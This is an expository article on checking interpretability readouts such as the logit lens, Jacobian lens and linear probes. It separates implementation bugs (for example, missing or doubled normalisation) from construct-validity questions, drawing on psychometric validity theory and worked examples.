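# Implementation Fidelity and Construct Validity in Interpretability Measurements

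## Reading a model's hidden states, and two ways a reading can be wrong

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and output. Much of the evidence comes from readouts, procedures that turn the network's internal numbers into something a person can interpret, such as a ranked list of words or a score between 0 and 1. A researcher might use a readout to report that a language model is about to output "Paris", or that it represents a certain sentence as false.

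Such a report can be wrong because the program computed something other than what the method prescribes. Implementation fidelity is the degree to which a computation follows the readout's specification. The report can also be wrong when the program is correct, because the number tracks a different property from the one reported. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the reading as a measure of the named property. Psychologists call a property that nobody can observe directly a construct. Belief, syntax and awareness of being tested are examples.

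### From text to scores

A transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that every position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

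$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the initial lookup and the other terms are the updates from each layer. A hidden state is the value of this sum at one layer and one position.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector by rescaling it to a standard size and multiplying each coordinate by a gain learned in training. A matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, then converts the result into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

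A lens applies this last stretch of the model to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The common lenses all fit one formula:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the formula gives the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The tuned lens learns $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, sets $A_\ell$ to an average of derivatives over many texts. These derivatives measure how much a small change in the hidden state alters the residual stream near the end of the network.

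A linear probe does without the unembedding. A researcher collects hidden states for labelled examples, say sentences marked true or false, and fits weights $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

predicts the label as well as possible. The function $g$ is a softmax for categories and does nothing for a numerical target. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a course chapter, put the contrast this way: a probe needs a set of labels in advance and separate training at each layer, whereas the logit lens reuses the model's own prediction head. The price of the lens is that it can only return tokens. A probe can target a property for which no single word exists, provided somebody has labelled examples of it.

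### One hidden state, read twice

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the hidden state halfway through a model is $h = (7, 1)$ and the vocabulary has three words. The normalisation divides $h$ by the root mean square of its coordinates, $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, then applies the gains 0.5 and 3, which gives $(0.7, 0.6)$. Multiplying this by each word's row of the unembedding gives the logit-lens reading. A programmer who forgets the normalisation multiplies $(7, 1)$ by those rows instead.

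| Word | Row of the unembedding | Correct score | Correct probability | Score without normalisation | Probability without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 1.3 | 54% | 8 | 0.7% |
| Rome | (2, −1) | 0.8 | 33% | 13 | 99.3% |
| blue | (−1, 1) | −0.1 | 13% | −6 | under 0.1% |

The faulty program raises no error. It returns Rome, a plausible answer because it is a European capital, and gives it a much higher probability than the correct program gives Paris. A program that applied the division but not the gains would still rank Rome first, at 72%, because dividing all coordinates by the same number cannot change the order of the words. In this example, the gains move Paris ahead.

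Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, documents such a mistake in measurements of the OLMo models, which normalise after each block. A calculation that skips this step overstates what an attention head writes to the residual stream by a factor of about three. A test that set only a lower bound on the ratio of the calculated amount to the true amount would have missed the error, so the test needs an upper bound as well.

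Reading the wrong layer can be hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of Jacobian lenses posted online, went through four versions with wrong conventions, and each gave plausible numbers. One version captured the vector entering a block instead of the vector leaving it, yet its lens matched a published one with a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical direction. Neighbouring layers look alike by this measure because most of the residual stream passes through each layer unchanged. Even an untrained network scored 0.509 on it against the trained one.

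A correctly calculated reading, such as 54% for "Paris", can still be misinterpreted. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens as revealing what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. On that account, "Paris" is the model's likely next word at that point. But if the prompt asks which language people speak in the city of the Louvre, "Paris" might be an intermediate step towards "French" and never a candidate for output. It might also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the lens might favour some words whatever the text. The arithmetic is the same under all these explanations. A probe's reading can be misinterpreted in the same way. With weights $(0.5, -1)$ and an offset of $-1$, a probe gives this hidden state a probability of 0.82 for the label "true", but it may have learned the topic or phrasing that true sentences in its training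 data happened to share.

### Checking the computation

Fidelity means that an implementation matches its specification, so a programmer can test it without a theory of what the model's hidden states represent. Four checks come up repeatedly, and most of the worked examples come from attempts to rebuild the Jacobian lens.

A lens applied to the last layer must reproduce the model's own output, because there are no later layers to skip. The program in the table above would fail this test. In *JLence*, a reproduction of the Jacobian lens on four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the difference between the lens's scores and the model's was exactly zero. This took some care because Gemma models have their own peculiarities, including a function that caps large scores.

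A correct implementation must also reproduce known methods in special cases. Replacing the Jacobian lens's matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, should give the logit lens. It did so exactly in *JLence* and also in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post about GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

If a method relies on derivatives, they must match finite differences, which one computes by moving the hidden state up and down by a small step, running the rest of the network both times and dividing the change in output by the change in input. The GPT-2 post used 64-bit arithmetic and reports a largest relative error below one part in a million. *JLence* used 32-bit arithmetic and got errors of 0.5 to 2.1%, but only with a suitable step. On the largest model, Gemma-2-9b, the error was 0.5% with a step of 0.1, 7% with 0.01 and 33% with 0.001, because subtracting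 two large and nearly equal numbers loses most of their accurate digits. A correct derivative can therefore fail the check if the step is too small.

Finally, the procedure must recover a signal that the researcher has planted. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates the exponent of a curve. Given artificial curves with exponents of 2 and 4, its fitting code returned 2.00 and 4.00. These tests ran without the model, so they validate only the fitting code; the measurements taken from the model needed separate controls. The size of the planted signal also matters. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), detection became reliable only once the injected signal was about 7.7 times as large as the value for the real data. The study's negative result is therefore evidence against effects of that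 size or larger, but not against smaller ones.

Some researchers plant a whole mechanism in a model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs, for sorting or checking parentheses, into a transformer's weights, so the right interpretation is known in advance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary language with models in which a fixed number of neurons fire on each pass. Tests on such models go beyond fidelity because they compare an interpretation with the truth. It is unclear how far the results apply to models that were not designed to be readable.

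### Support for an interpretation

Construct validity has no equivalent of the zero-difference test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), drawing on a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, frames it as whether observations support their intended interpretation. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the scores rather than to the instrument alone, a point that *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) takes from modern measurement theory. A logit-lens reading might be good evidence about the model's next word but poor evidence about its intermediate reasoning. Several kinds of evidence can support an interpretation, such as agreement with other methods and insensitivity to properties that should not matter.

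Evaluators of health and social programmes separated these questions long before anyone looked inside a language model. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson et al., 2007) defines fidelity as the degree to which staff deliver a programme as its developers intended. If a parenting course has no effect, the course may be useless, or the trainers may have dropped half the sessions. Evaluators use the term "Type III error" for blaming the course when the delivery was at fault.

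Computer simulation has a similar pair of terms. Verification means checking whether the program behaves as its author believes it does, and validation means checking whether the model resembles the real system closely enough for its purpose. Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, trace perhaps the first clear definitions to a 1968 paper by Fishman and Kiviat. Before that, authors often swapped the words or used one for both. For example, a much-cited 1967 article about validation had "verification" in its title.

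### Why each question needs its own answer

A correctly implemented computation can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether certain directions in a model's hidden states lay within a "moral subspace", the span of directions that separate moral content from other content. At the token just before the model's reply, directions already known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set by random directions. A low score at that position therefore could not show that a direction was unrelated to morality. The problem was the choice of position, so correcting the code would not have fixed it.

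Code with a bug can also produce good results, so good results are weak evidence that the code is correct. For example, a lens that reads the neighbouring layer by mistake will often rank nearly the same words at the top, and its readings might well predict what the model does next. That success would be evidence for the procedure that ran rather than the one named in the write-up.

This is why fidelity has to be checked first. Suppose the programmer who forgot the normalisation tests whether the lens predicts the model's output, finds that "Rome" almost never follows, and concludes that the logit lens does not work. This is a Type III error, because the experiment tested a different formula. It can't show whether the logit lens works until someone fixes the program and runs it again.

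### When the specification leaves choices open

All of this assumes a specification complete enough to follow. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow detailed guidelines as vague ones. Published descriptions of readouts can also be vague in ways that affect the result. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their notation for simplicity, so a reader who coded their logit-lens formula literally would reproduce the error in the table. Gurnee and colleagues' main formula uses derivatives of the final layer. They explain in an appendix that the default lens uses the layer before it, because including the last one sometimes adds noise, so a programmer could follow either version and claim fidelity.

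Some open implementation choices do not affect the reading. The main formula for the Jacobian lens averages over all pairs of an earlier and a later position, while the paper's pseudocode sums over the later positions and averages only over the earlier ones. For texts of equal length, the two matrices differ by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

The effects of other choices depend on the model. Gurnee and colleagues average across a thousand text sequences, but on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 they found that ten were enough to beat the other lenses, and that leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence brought no meaningful improvement. On GPT-2 small, according to the GPT-2 post, leaving out early positions improved the median rank of the correct word in the early layers from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. The post's main runs used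 30 sequences, and a refit on 150 changed little. The identity check cannot distinguish these versions because it replaces the matrix in which they differ. A finite-difference check cannot distinguish them either, because it would confirm the derivatives whichever positions went into the average.

Programme evaluators meet the same difficulty when local staff adapt a course. Carroll and colleagues recommend varying the components to find out which ones are essential to the outcomes, and keeping to the whole programme until that is known. For a readout, this means varying each open setting and checking how much the reading changes. A setting is an implementation detail if changing it hardly affects the reading, but it is part of what the lens measures if changing it shifts the median rank twentyfold. In that case, validity evidence gathered under one value does not automatically apply to another.

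## Kinds of validity evidence and the tests they call for

Psychologists had to work out what counts as evidence of validity because many of their tests had no accepted standard to compare scores against. An employer can compare job applicants' test scores with their later performance at work, but no available measurement can serve as the standard for a test of anxiety or hostility. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that such a test can be defended only if the interpretation of its scores yields predictions that observation could contradict.

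### A construct and the predictions around it

They imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) This correlation is enough if the aim is only to predict sweating. But a psychologist who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat over a failed exam. The psychologist finds that X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is. If X measured ambition, it should correlate with social class or vocational aim, but it hardly does, so the psychologist keeps the anxiety interpretation and rejects the ambition one.

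A probe that sorts angry emails from calm ones is like test X before anyone has interpreted it. Its accuracy measures how well it sorts. If a researcher claims that its score measures the model's representation of the writer's anger, they need to rule out other explanations, such as that the probe detects swear words.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. For the anger probe, one such law might be that the score rises when a writer complains coldly, but without rude words, about a third broken promise. Another might be that the model's reply is more conciliatory when the score is high. Researchers who accept different networks will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed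 hostility, the same result may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Researchers may disagree in the same way about "belief" in a language model. Some may ask only that a hidden state separate true sentences from false ones, while others may also expect the state to govern what the model asserts.

A prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, because the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or because the experiment was flawed, and the failure alone does not show which. For a readout, experimental flaws include a faulty implementation. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to revise either the test or the theory, but then require new data, because a revision will fit the results that prompted it.

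They also doubted that a single coefficient could express construct validity, though data can sometimes set bounds on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common. If the anger score correlates 0.40 with the length of the email, and anger as the researcher defines it has nothing to do with length, then at least 16% of the score's stable variation is irrelevant to anger.

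### Interpretations, uses and causes

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, widened the idea of validity to an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Because this includes actions, an anger score might be good enough to compare the average tone of two collections of email but too noisy to decide which message a human should read first.

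Messick named two ways an interpretation can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the measure misses part of the construct, as when an anger probe responds to insults but not to sarcasm. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the measure, as when poor readers fail a science test because of its wording. A measure can have both faults. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence, but a harmful outcome counts against validity only if it stems from one of these faults.

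The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations publish jointly, take a similar approach. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, ranks them among the most authoritative sources on measurement in the social sciences. *Validity in Psychological Tests*, an online textbook chapter, describes the sources of evidence that psychologists now use: test content, the processes by which people arrive at their answers, the internal structure of the test, relations with other variables, and the consequences of testing. Evidence about how people arrive at their answers can reveal problems that are not visible in their scores. In one study, interviews with ten- and eleven-year-olds who were learning English showed that some of them understood the science but answered questions incorrectly because the phrasing misled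 them.

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected most of this framework. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, a test can be valid whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for its validity. They considered correlations with other attributes irrelevant to validity and argued that research should instead trace how the attribute affects the scores.

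The two views can disagree about a particular probe. Suppose an anger score predicts conciliatory replies, matches a lens's output and does not depend on length. On Messick's account, the interpretation has good support and remains open to revision. On the causal account, the score is invalid if the model has no state that represents anger and the correlations all come from something that usually accompanies anger in email. A very noisy score could still be valid on the causal account, because noise makes a test measure an attribute less well without changing which attribute it measures.

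The causal definition can be criticized for stating what must be true without giving a way to find out. This criticism applies less to readouts than to questionnaires, because the step from hidden state to probe score is a known calculation, while nobody can trace every step from a person's anxiety to a tick on a form. Researchers still need to establish whether the hidden state varies with the attribute, and the kinds of evidence that psychologists developed remain the practical way to investigate that.

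### The matching tests of a readout

For each kind of evidence, the table gives a test of the claim that a probe's score measures how angry the model represents the writer of an email as being.

| Evidence | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Refit the probe with another random seed or another sample of emails; reword emails without changing their tone | The emails' ranking changes substantially |
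| Content | List the forms that anger takes, including sarcasm and cold politeness, and test each one | The score rises only for insults |
| Convergent | Compare the score with a method that works differently, such as asking the model how angry the writer is | The two disagree although each is reliable |
| Discriminant | Vary a nuisance, such as length or topic, and hold the anger constant | The score follows the nuisance |
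| Criterion | Predict an outcome that researchers accept as a standard, such as whether the model's reply tries to calm the writer | The score predicts no better than a count of rude words |
| Consequences of intervention | Move the hidden state along the probe's direction, then by the same distance along random directions | The reply stays the same, or random directions change it as much |
| Comparability across models | Repeat the procedure in a second model and compare what equal scores predict | The same score goes with different behaviour |

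The theory of the construct determines how stable a reading should be, so stability does not always support validity. If a lens is meant to track what the model expects at each token, a reading that stays constant through a whole paragraph is evidence against the lens. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about the items of a test, where high agreement supports validity only if the theory calls for it and in some cases lowers validity.

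Human labels are an imperfect criterion for a probe because they describe the email rather than the model. If people see anger in an email but the model does not represent any, a perfect readout of the model would disagree with the labels. High accuracy on labelled data therefore establishes decodability, meaning that the label can be predicted from the hidden states, but it does not show whether the model uses that information. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a correlation can also be too high. Intelligence grows with age in childhood, so an intelligence-test item should correlate with age, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among primary-school pupils would be suspect.

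An imperfect criterion can still be useful in the early stages of developing a measure. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. Similarly, a probe might start from human labels and become a better guide to the model's behaviour than those labels, but showing this would require evidence from outside the labels.

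Discriminant evidence is never complete, because a researcher can show that a measure differs from measures of a few other constructs but not from measures of every other construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, compare this to proving that an object does not exist. Interpretability researchers have added other checks, including control tasks with arbitrary labels, edits that change only a nuisance variable, and runs of the same readout on an untrained network.

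### Two concepts, two readouts

Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as regions of one scale. Reliability is agreement between measurements of the same trait by very similar methods, and validity is agreement between measurements of the same trait by very different methods. Every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

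In the matrices they assembled from published research, the methods often affected the correlations more than the traits did. In data from 1934, pupils' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, activity in a running wheel served as a measure of both hunger and thirst. The two measures correlated 0.87, about as closely as each correlated with a repeat of itself, so the wheel barely distinguished between the two drives.

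The same analysis works for readouts. Suppose a researcher gathers 500 emails in which anger and medical subject matter vary independently, and measures each concept in two ways. The lens reading is the average score of a short list of words, such as "furious" for anger and "patient" for medicine. The probe reading comes from a classifier trained on labelled emails. All the numbers below are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations of each reading with a repetition of itself.

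| | Anger, lens | Medicine, lens | Anger, probe | Medicine, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, lens | (0.85) | | | |
| Medicine, lens | 0.25 | (0.85) | | |
| Anger, probe | 0.70 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Medicine, probe | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.85) |

This pattern supports validity. Lens and probe agree at 0.70 when they read the same concept, well above the 0.10 between readings that share neither concept nor method. The 0.70 is also above the 0.25 between different concepts read by the same method, a comparison that many psychological tests failed. Campbell and Fiske also required the relations among traits (here, concepts) to follow the same pattern under every method, but checking this takes at least three concepts.

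A simple model shows where such numbers can come from. Write the reading of concept $c$ by method $m$ as

$$x_{cm} = a\,T_c + b\,M_m + s\,S + e_{cm}.$$

Here $T_c$ is the concept, $M_m$ is a bias specific to the lens or to the probe, $S$ is a bias that affects both, and $e_{cm}$ is random error. The terms on the right are uncorrelated. $T_c$, $M_m$ and $S$ each have variance 1, and the error brings the total variance of each reading to 1. Two readings of the same concept by different methods then have a correlation of $a^2 + s^2$. The correlation is $b^2 + s^2$ for different concepts read by the same method, and $s^2$ for readings that share neither concept nor method. The matrix above uses $a^2 = 0.60$, $b^2 = 0.15$ and $s^2 = 0.10$. The next table compares it with two invented failures.

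| Correlation between | Supports validity | Bias specific to each readout | Bias that both readouts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept, lens and probe | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Different concepts, same readout | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Different concepts, lens and probe | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| A reading and its repetition | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When each readout has its own bias, the pattern resembles the one from the schoolchildren. For instance, the lens might score every listed word higher after short emails, while both probes respond to formal language. The two anger readings would then barely agree, so a researcher who compared them would notice the problem.

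A bias common to both readouts is harder to notice. Lens and probe agree on anger at 0.70, as in the valid case, and a study that measured only anger would report strong convergent evidence. Measuring medicine as well exposes the mistake, because the anger lens agrees with the medicine probe at 0.65, almost as well as with the anger probe. Subtracting 0.65 from 0.70 leaves $a^2 = 0.05$, so the concept accounts for 5% of the variance in each reading, compared with 60% in the valid case.

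Such a bias is a realistic worry because a lens and a probe usually read the same hidden state, so anything that affects the whole vector, such as text length, can affect both measurements. Campbell and Fiske advised choosing methods whose data sources differ as much as possible. For a language model, that could mean adding a behavioural measure, such as the share of replies that apologise to the writer.

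Low agreement also has several possible explanations. One is random error, which limits how strongly two readings can correlate. Under the usual assumptions, the limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the lens had a reliability of 0.36 and the probe 0.85, their expected correlation would be at most about 0.55, even if both measured only anger. Where noise cannot explain the disagreement, Campbell and Fiske offer several possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. For example, a model might have one state that responds to insults and another that responds to disappointment, but none that corresponds to anger in general.

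Later researchers fitted statistical models to these matrices instead of comparing the entries by eye. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* describes problems with this approach, including fitting procedures that fail to converge and disagreement over which model to fit. It proposes returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but applying them to correlations between latent variables, each of which a measurement model estimates from several indicators.

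### From psychology to machine learning

Machine learning took up these ideas largely through research on fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in 2021, applied construct validity and reliability to computational systems. Such systems often predict something easy to record instead of the quantity that matters. For example, a health-care algorithm used the cost of treatment as a proxy for medical need and underestimated the needs of Black patients. In this framework, reliability concerns random error and validity concerns systematic error (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025). Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, including content, convergent, predictive and hypothesis validity. Hypothesis validity concerns whether the measurements support what researchers already know about the construct.

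*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) applied the framework to language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many are presented as measuring something abstract, such as safety or robustness. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They found recurring problems in how benchmark designers define what they are measuring, choose tasks and score answers, and concluded that these problems undermine the claims people make from the results. The paper gives eight recommendations for designing better benchmarks. The review shows that weak validity arguments are common even when researchers can see everything being scored. It concerns model outputs, so it does not settle how to validate a reading of hidden states.

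Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turned discriminant evidence into a statistical test. Let $f$ be a classifier's output, $Y$ the outcome it should predict and $\tilde{Y}$ an outcome it should not be predicting. The test asks whether

$$E[\ell(\tilde{Y}, f)] > E[\ell(Y, f)],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error after separate calibration for each outcome. If several acceptable outcomes stand in for the intended one, the inequality has to hold for each of them. On data about university admissions, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but could not establish it with respect to race. Coston counts a failure of this kind as inconclusive, since the test may miss validity that is there.

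For the anger probe, $Y$ would be the anger label and $\tilde{Y}$ the presence of rude words. Passing the test would be useful but modest evidence, because the probe only has to predict anger better than it predicts rude words, and it could do so while relying heavily on them.

### How far the analogy holds

Test-makers have always wanted to experiment directly on the attribute a test measures, but have mostly had to use indirect means. Cronbach and Meehl describe studies in which psychologists coached pupils or told them to try to impress an employer. In the most drastic case, patients did worse on a maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. The psychologist who devised the maze test took this as evidence that it measured planning ability better than the verbal tests did.

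The experiment is routine with a language model. A researcher can run the same model on the same text many times, changing only one hidden state, and earlier runs don't affect later ones.

This power does not automatically provide validity evidence. The probe in the earlier worked example had weights $(0.5, -1)$ and gave the hidden state $(7, 1)$ a probability of 0.82 for the label "true". Adding twice the weights moves the hidden state to $(8, -1)$ and raises the probability to 0.98. The probability would rise whatever the probe had learned in training, because its score is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Only a change in what the model then writes can be evidence of validity.

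A change in the model's replies shows that the direction affects behavior, but not that it is correctly labeled as anger. Moving the state along a direction for rudeness might also make replies more conciliatory. The causal definition of validity instead requires that a change in the attribute produce a change in the probe's reading. To test that, the researcher has to alter the model's representation of anger without using the probe's own direction. Rewriting the email is the obvious way, but it assumes that the new wording changes that representation.

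Psychologists mostly correlate scores across people, whereas interpretability researchers usually correlate them across texts within a single model. Their results therefore depend on which texts they chose. For example, using a collection with hardly any angry emails would weaken every correlation that involves anger. Results from one model are also little evidence about another, because each model has its own hidden states and needs its own probe, and a score of 0.8 may not mean the same on both probes.

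The hardest difference is that the construct may not exist at all. Psychologists argue about how to define anxiety, but few doubt that people get anxious. It is often unclear whether a language model has anything that deserves to be called belief or awareness of being tested. If it doesn't, no readout of that construct can be valid by Borsboom and colleagues' definition, however accurate its predictions. Cronbach and Meehl tolerated more vagueness, accepting that psychologists would know precisely what anxiety is only once they knew all the laws involving it. But they still required a network of laws explicit enough for others to accept or reject. A researcher who borrows the word "belief" from human psychology and tests only whether a probe separates true sentences from false ones leaves most of that network untested.

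One solution is to define the construct more narrowly. Experiments can support or refute each part of the claim that "this direction separates true from false statements about cities, and moving along it changes the model's answers." Calling the same direction the model's belief adds further predictions, for instance that it also works for arithmetic and for sentences containing "not".

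## The logit lens as a measure of what a model predicts midway

In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens and applied it to hidden states from the middle of GPT-2. The results often looked like sensible guesses at the next word. Readers have since interpreted these guesses in several ways, and the evidence supports some interpretations much better than others.

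### GPT-2 layer by layer

nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, using part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 as input, and made three kinds of plot. The first showed the top token at each layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess at the rest of the word was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens returned "million" and then a comma, though the text continued with "billion". The second plot showed how each layer ranked the token that the model finally put first. By the middle layers, this token was usually near the top. The third showed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence shrank fairly smoothly with depth.

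nostalgebraist inferred that GPT-2 forms a decent guess somewhere in the middle and spends the remaining layers refining it. A more speculative inference concerned the input. After a single layer the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input token, so the model seemed to discard its input at once and work "in predictive space" from then on. Commenters objected that KL divergence is not a distance, so a steep drop need not mean that the hidden state moved far. nostalgebraist then checked how highly each layer ranked the input token. It often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, far higher than one would expect if the model had thrown it away.

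Another example in the post was a text that contains "when people say plasma" and then repeats the phrase up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The hidden state may have held the word all along in a form the lens could not decode. Alternatively, attention may have copied the word from its earlier position only in the late layers, in which case the lens output was accurate for the position being decoded. A follow-up plot favours the second explanation, since the lens kept ranking "plasma" high at the word's first occurrence.

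### Deleting the later layers

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from the model's own arithmetic. Write $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The final hidden state is then the state after layer $\ell$ plus all later updates, and the model's logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\!\left(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\right).$$

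Setting every update in the sum to zero leaves

$$\text{LogitLens}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens is commonly described as giving the model's prediction if computation stopped at layer $\ell$. If stopping means that the later layers add nothing, this is true by definition and needs no validity evidence. But it describes a shortened network that nobody trained. Training fitted the unembedding to states that had passed through every layer, and Belrose and colleagues point out that the later updates may have a non-zero average on which the model relies. For example, if the later layers lower the score of "the" on every text, a lens that omits them will always score "the" too high.

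The logit lens depends on a model's layers using similar coordinates, which the post illustrates with a thought experiment. It describes a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives and then works in the rotated coordinates. The model's outputs would be the same as GPT-2's, but the lens would return nonsense. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not behave like this. The first is that each layer adds to a running sum, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer. The second is that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

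Belrose and colleagues later found some support for this picture. They removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, one at a time, and only removing the first layer did much damage. This suggests that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates, but removing one layer is a much smaller change than removing the last twenty, as the lens does when it reads layer 12.

The derivation also assumes that the model normalises the input to each layer but not the running sum. Some transformers instead normalise the sum after every addition. For one such model, the chess network Leela, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses a modified lens that deletes the later updates but keeps the later normalisations.

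### What the last layer can check

At the last layer, the lens has no updates left to delete, so a correct program passes the last-layer check on any model, even the rotated GPT-2, whose middle layers the lens cannot read at all. The check can therefore expose mistakes in the code, but passing it is not evidence that the readings from earlier layers mean anything.

With some software, success at the last layer is not even evidence that the code is right at earlier layers. Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models can return a list of a model's hidden states. In a 2020 version of its GPT-2 code, *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, the program stores the vector that enters each block. After the last block, it applies the final normalisation before storing the result, so only the last entry in the list has been through that normalisation.

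A program that normalises every entry gets the earlier layers right but normalises the last one twice. A program that never normalises passes the last-layer check, because the library has already normalised that entry, but it gets all the other layers wrong. This second mistake is easy to make from published descriptions. For example, the logit-lens algorithm in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, multiplies each hidden state by the output matrix with no normalisation step.

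Models differ in this respect, so a programmer has to check each one. The library's current documentation, Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, warns that the last entry in the list does not always equal the final hidden state returned separately, because some models normalise or otherwise process that state before returning it.

Normalising twice can leave the top word unchanged. In the earlier example with Paris, Rome and blue, a second normalisation turns the correct vector $(0.7, 0.6)$ into about $(0.54, 2.76)$. The probability of Paris rises from 54% to 74%, blue rises from 13% to 25%, and Rome falls from 33% to 0.5%. Someone who checked only the top word would miss the error, but a study of the margin between Paris and Rome would report one that is far too large.

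Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, report this error in an earlier version of their paper. They study factual questions that models get wrong, and much of their analysis depends on the final scores. When they compared their doubly normalised scores with the real output of eight models, the top token matched in only 16 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96 to 100%. The average correlation between the faulty and true logits was at least 0.95 in every model, including the one with 16% agreement, so correlation would have been a poor way to detect the error.

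The error affected a conclusion. One experiment increased the final state's component along the correct token's row of the unembedding to the level typical of questions the model answers correctly. The earlier version reported that in Qwen2.5-3B this almost never made the correct token the top prediction. In the corrected version it did so for 90.7% of the questions the model had failed, and Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their division of models into two types. They had also changed the prompts and the selection of questions, so they do not attribute the whole difference to the normalisation.

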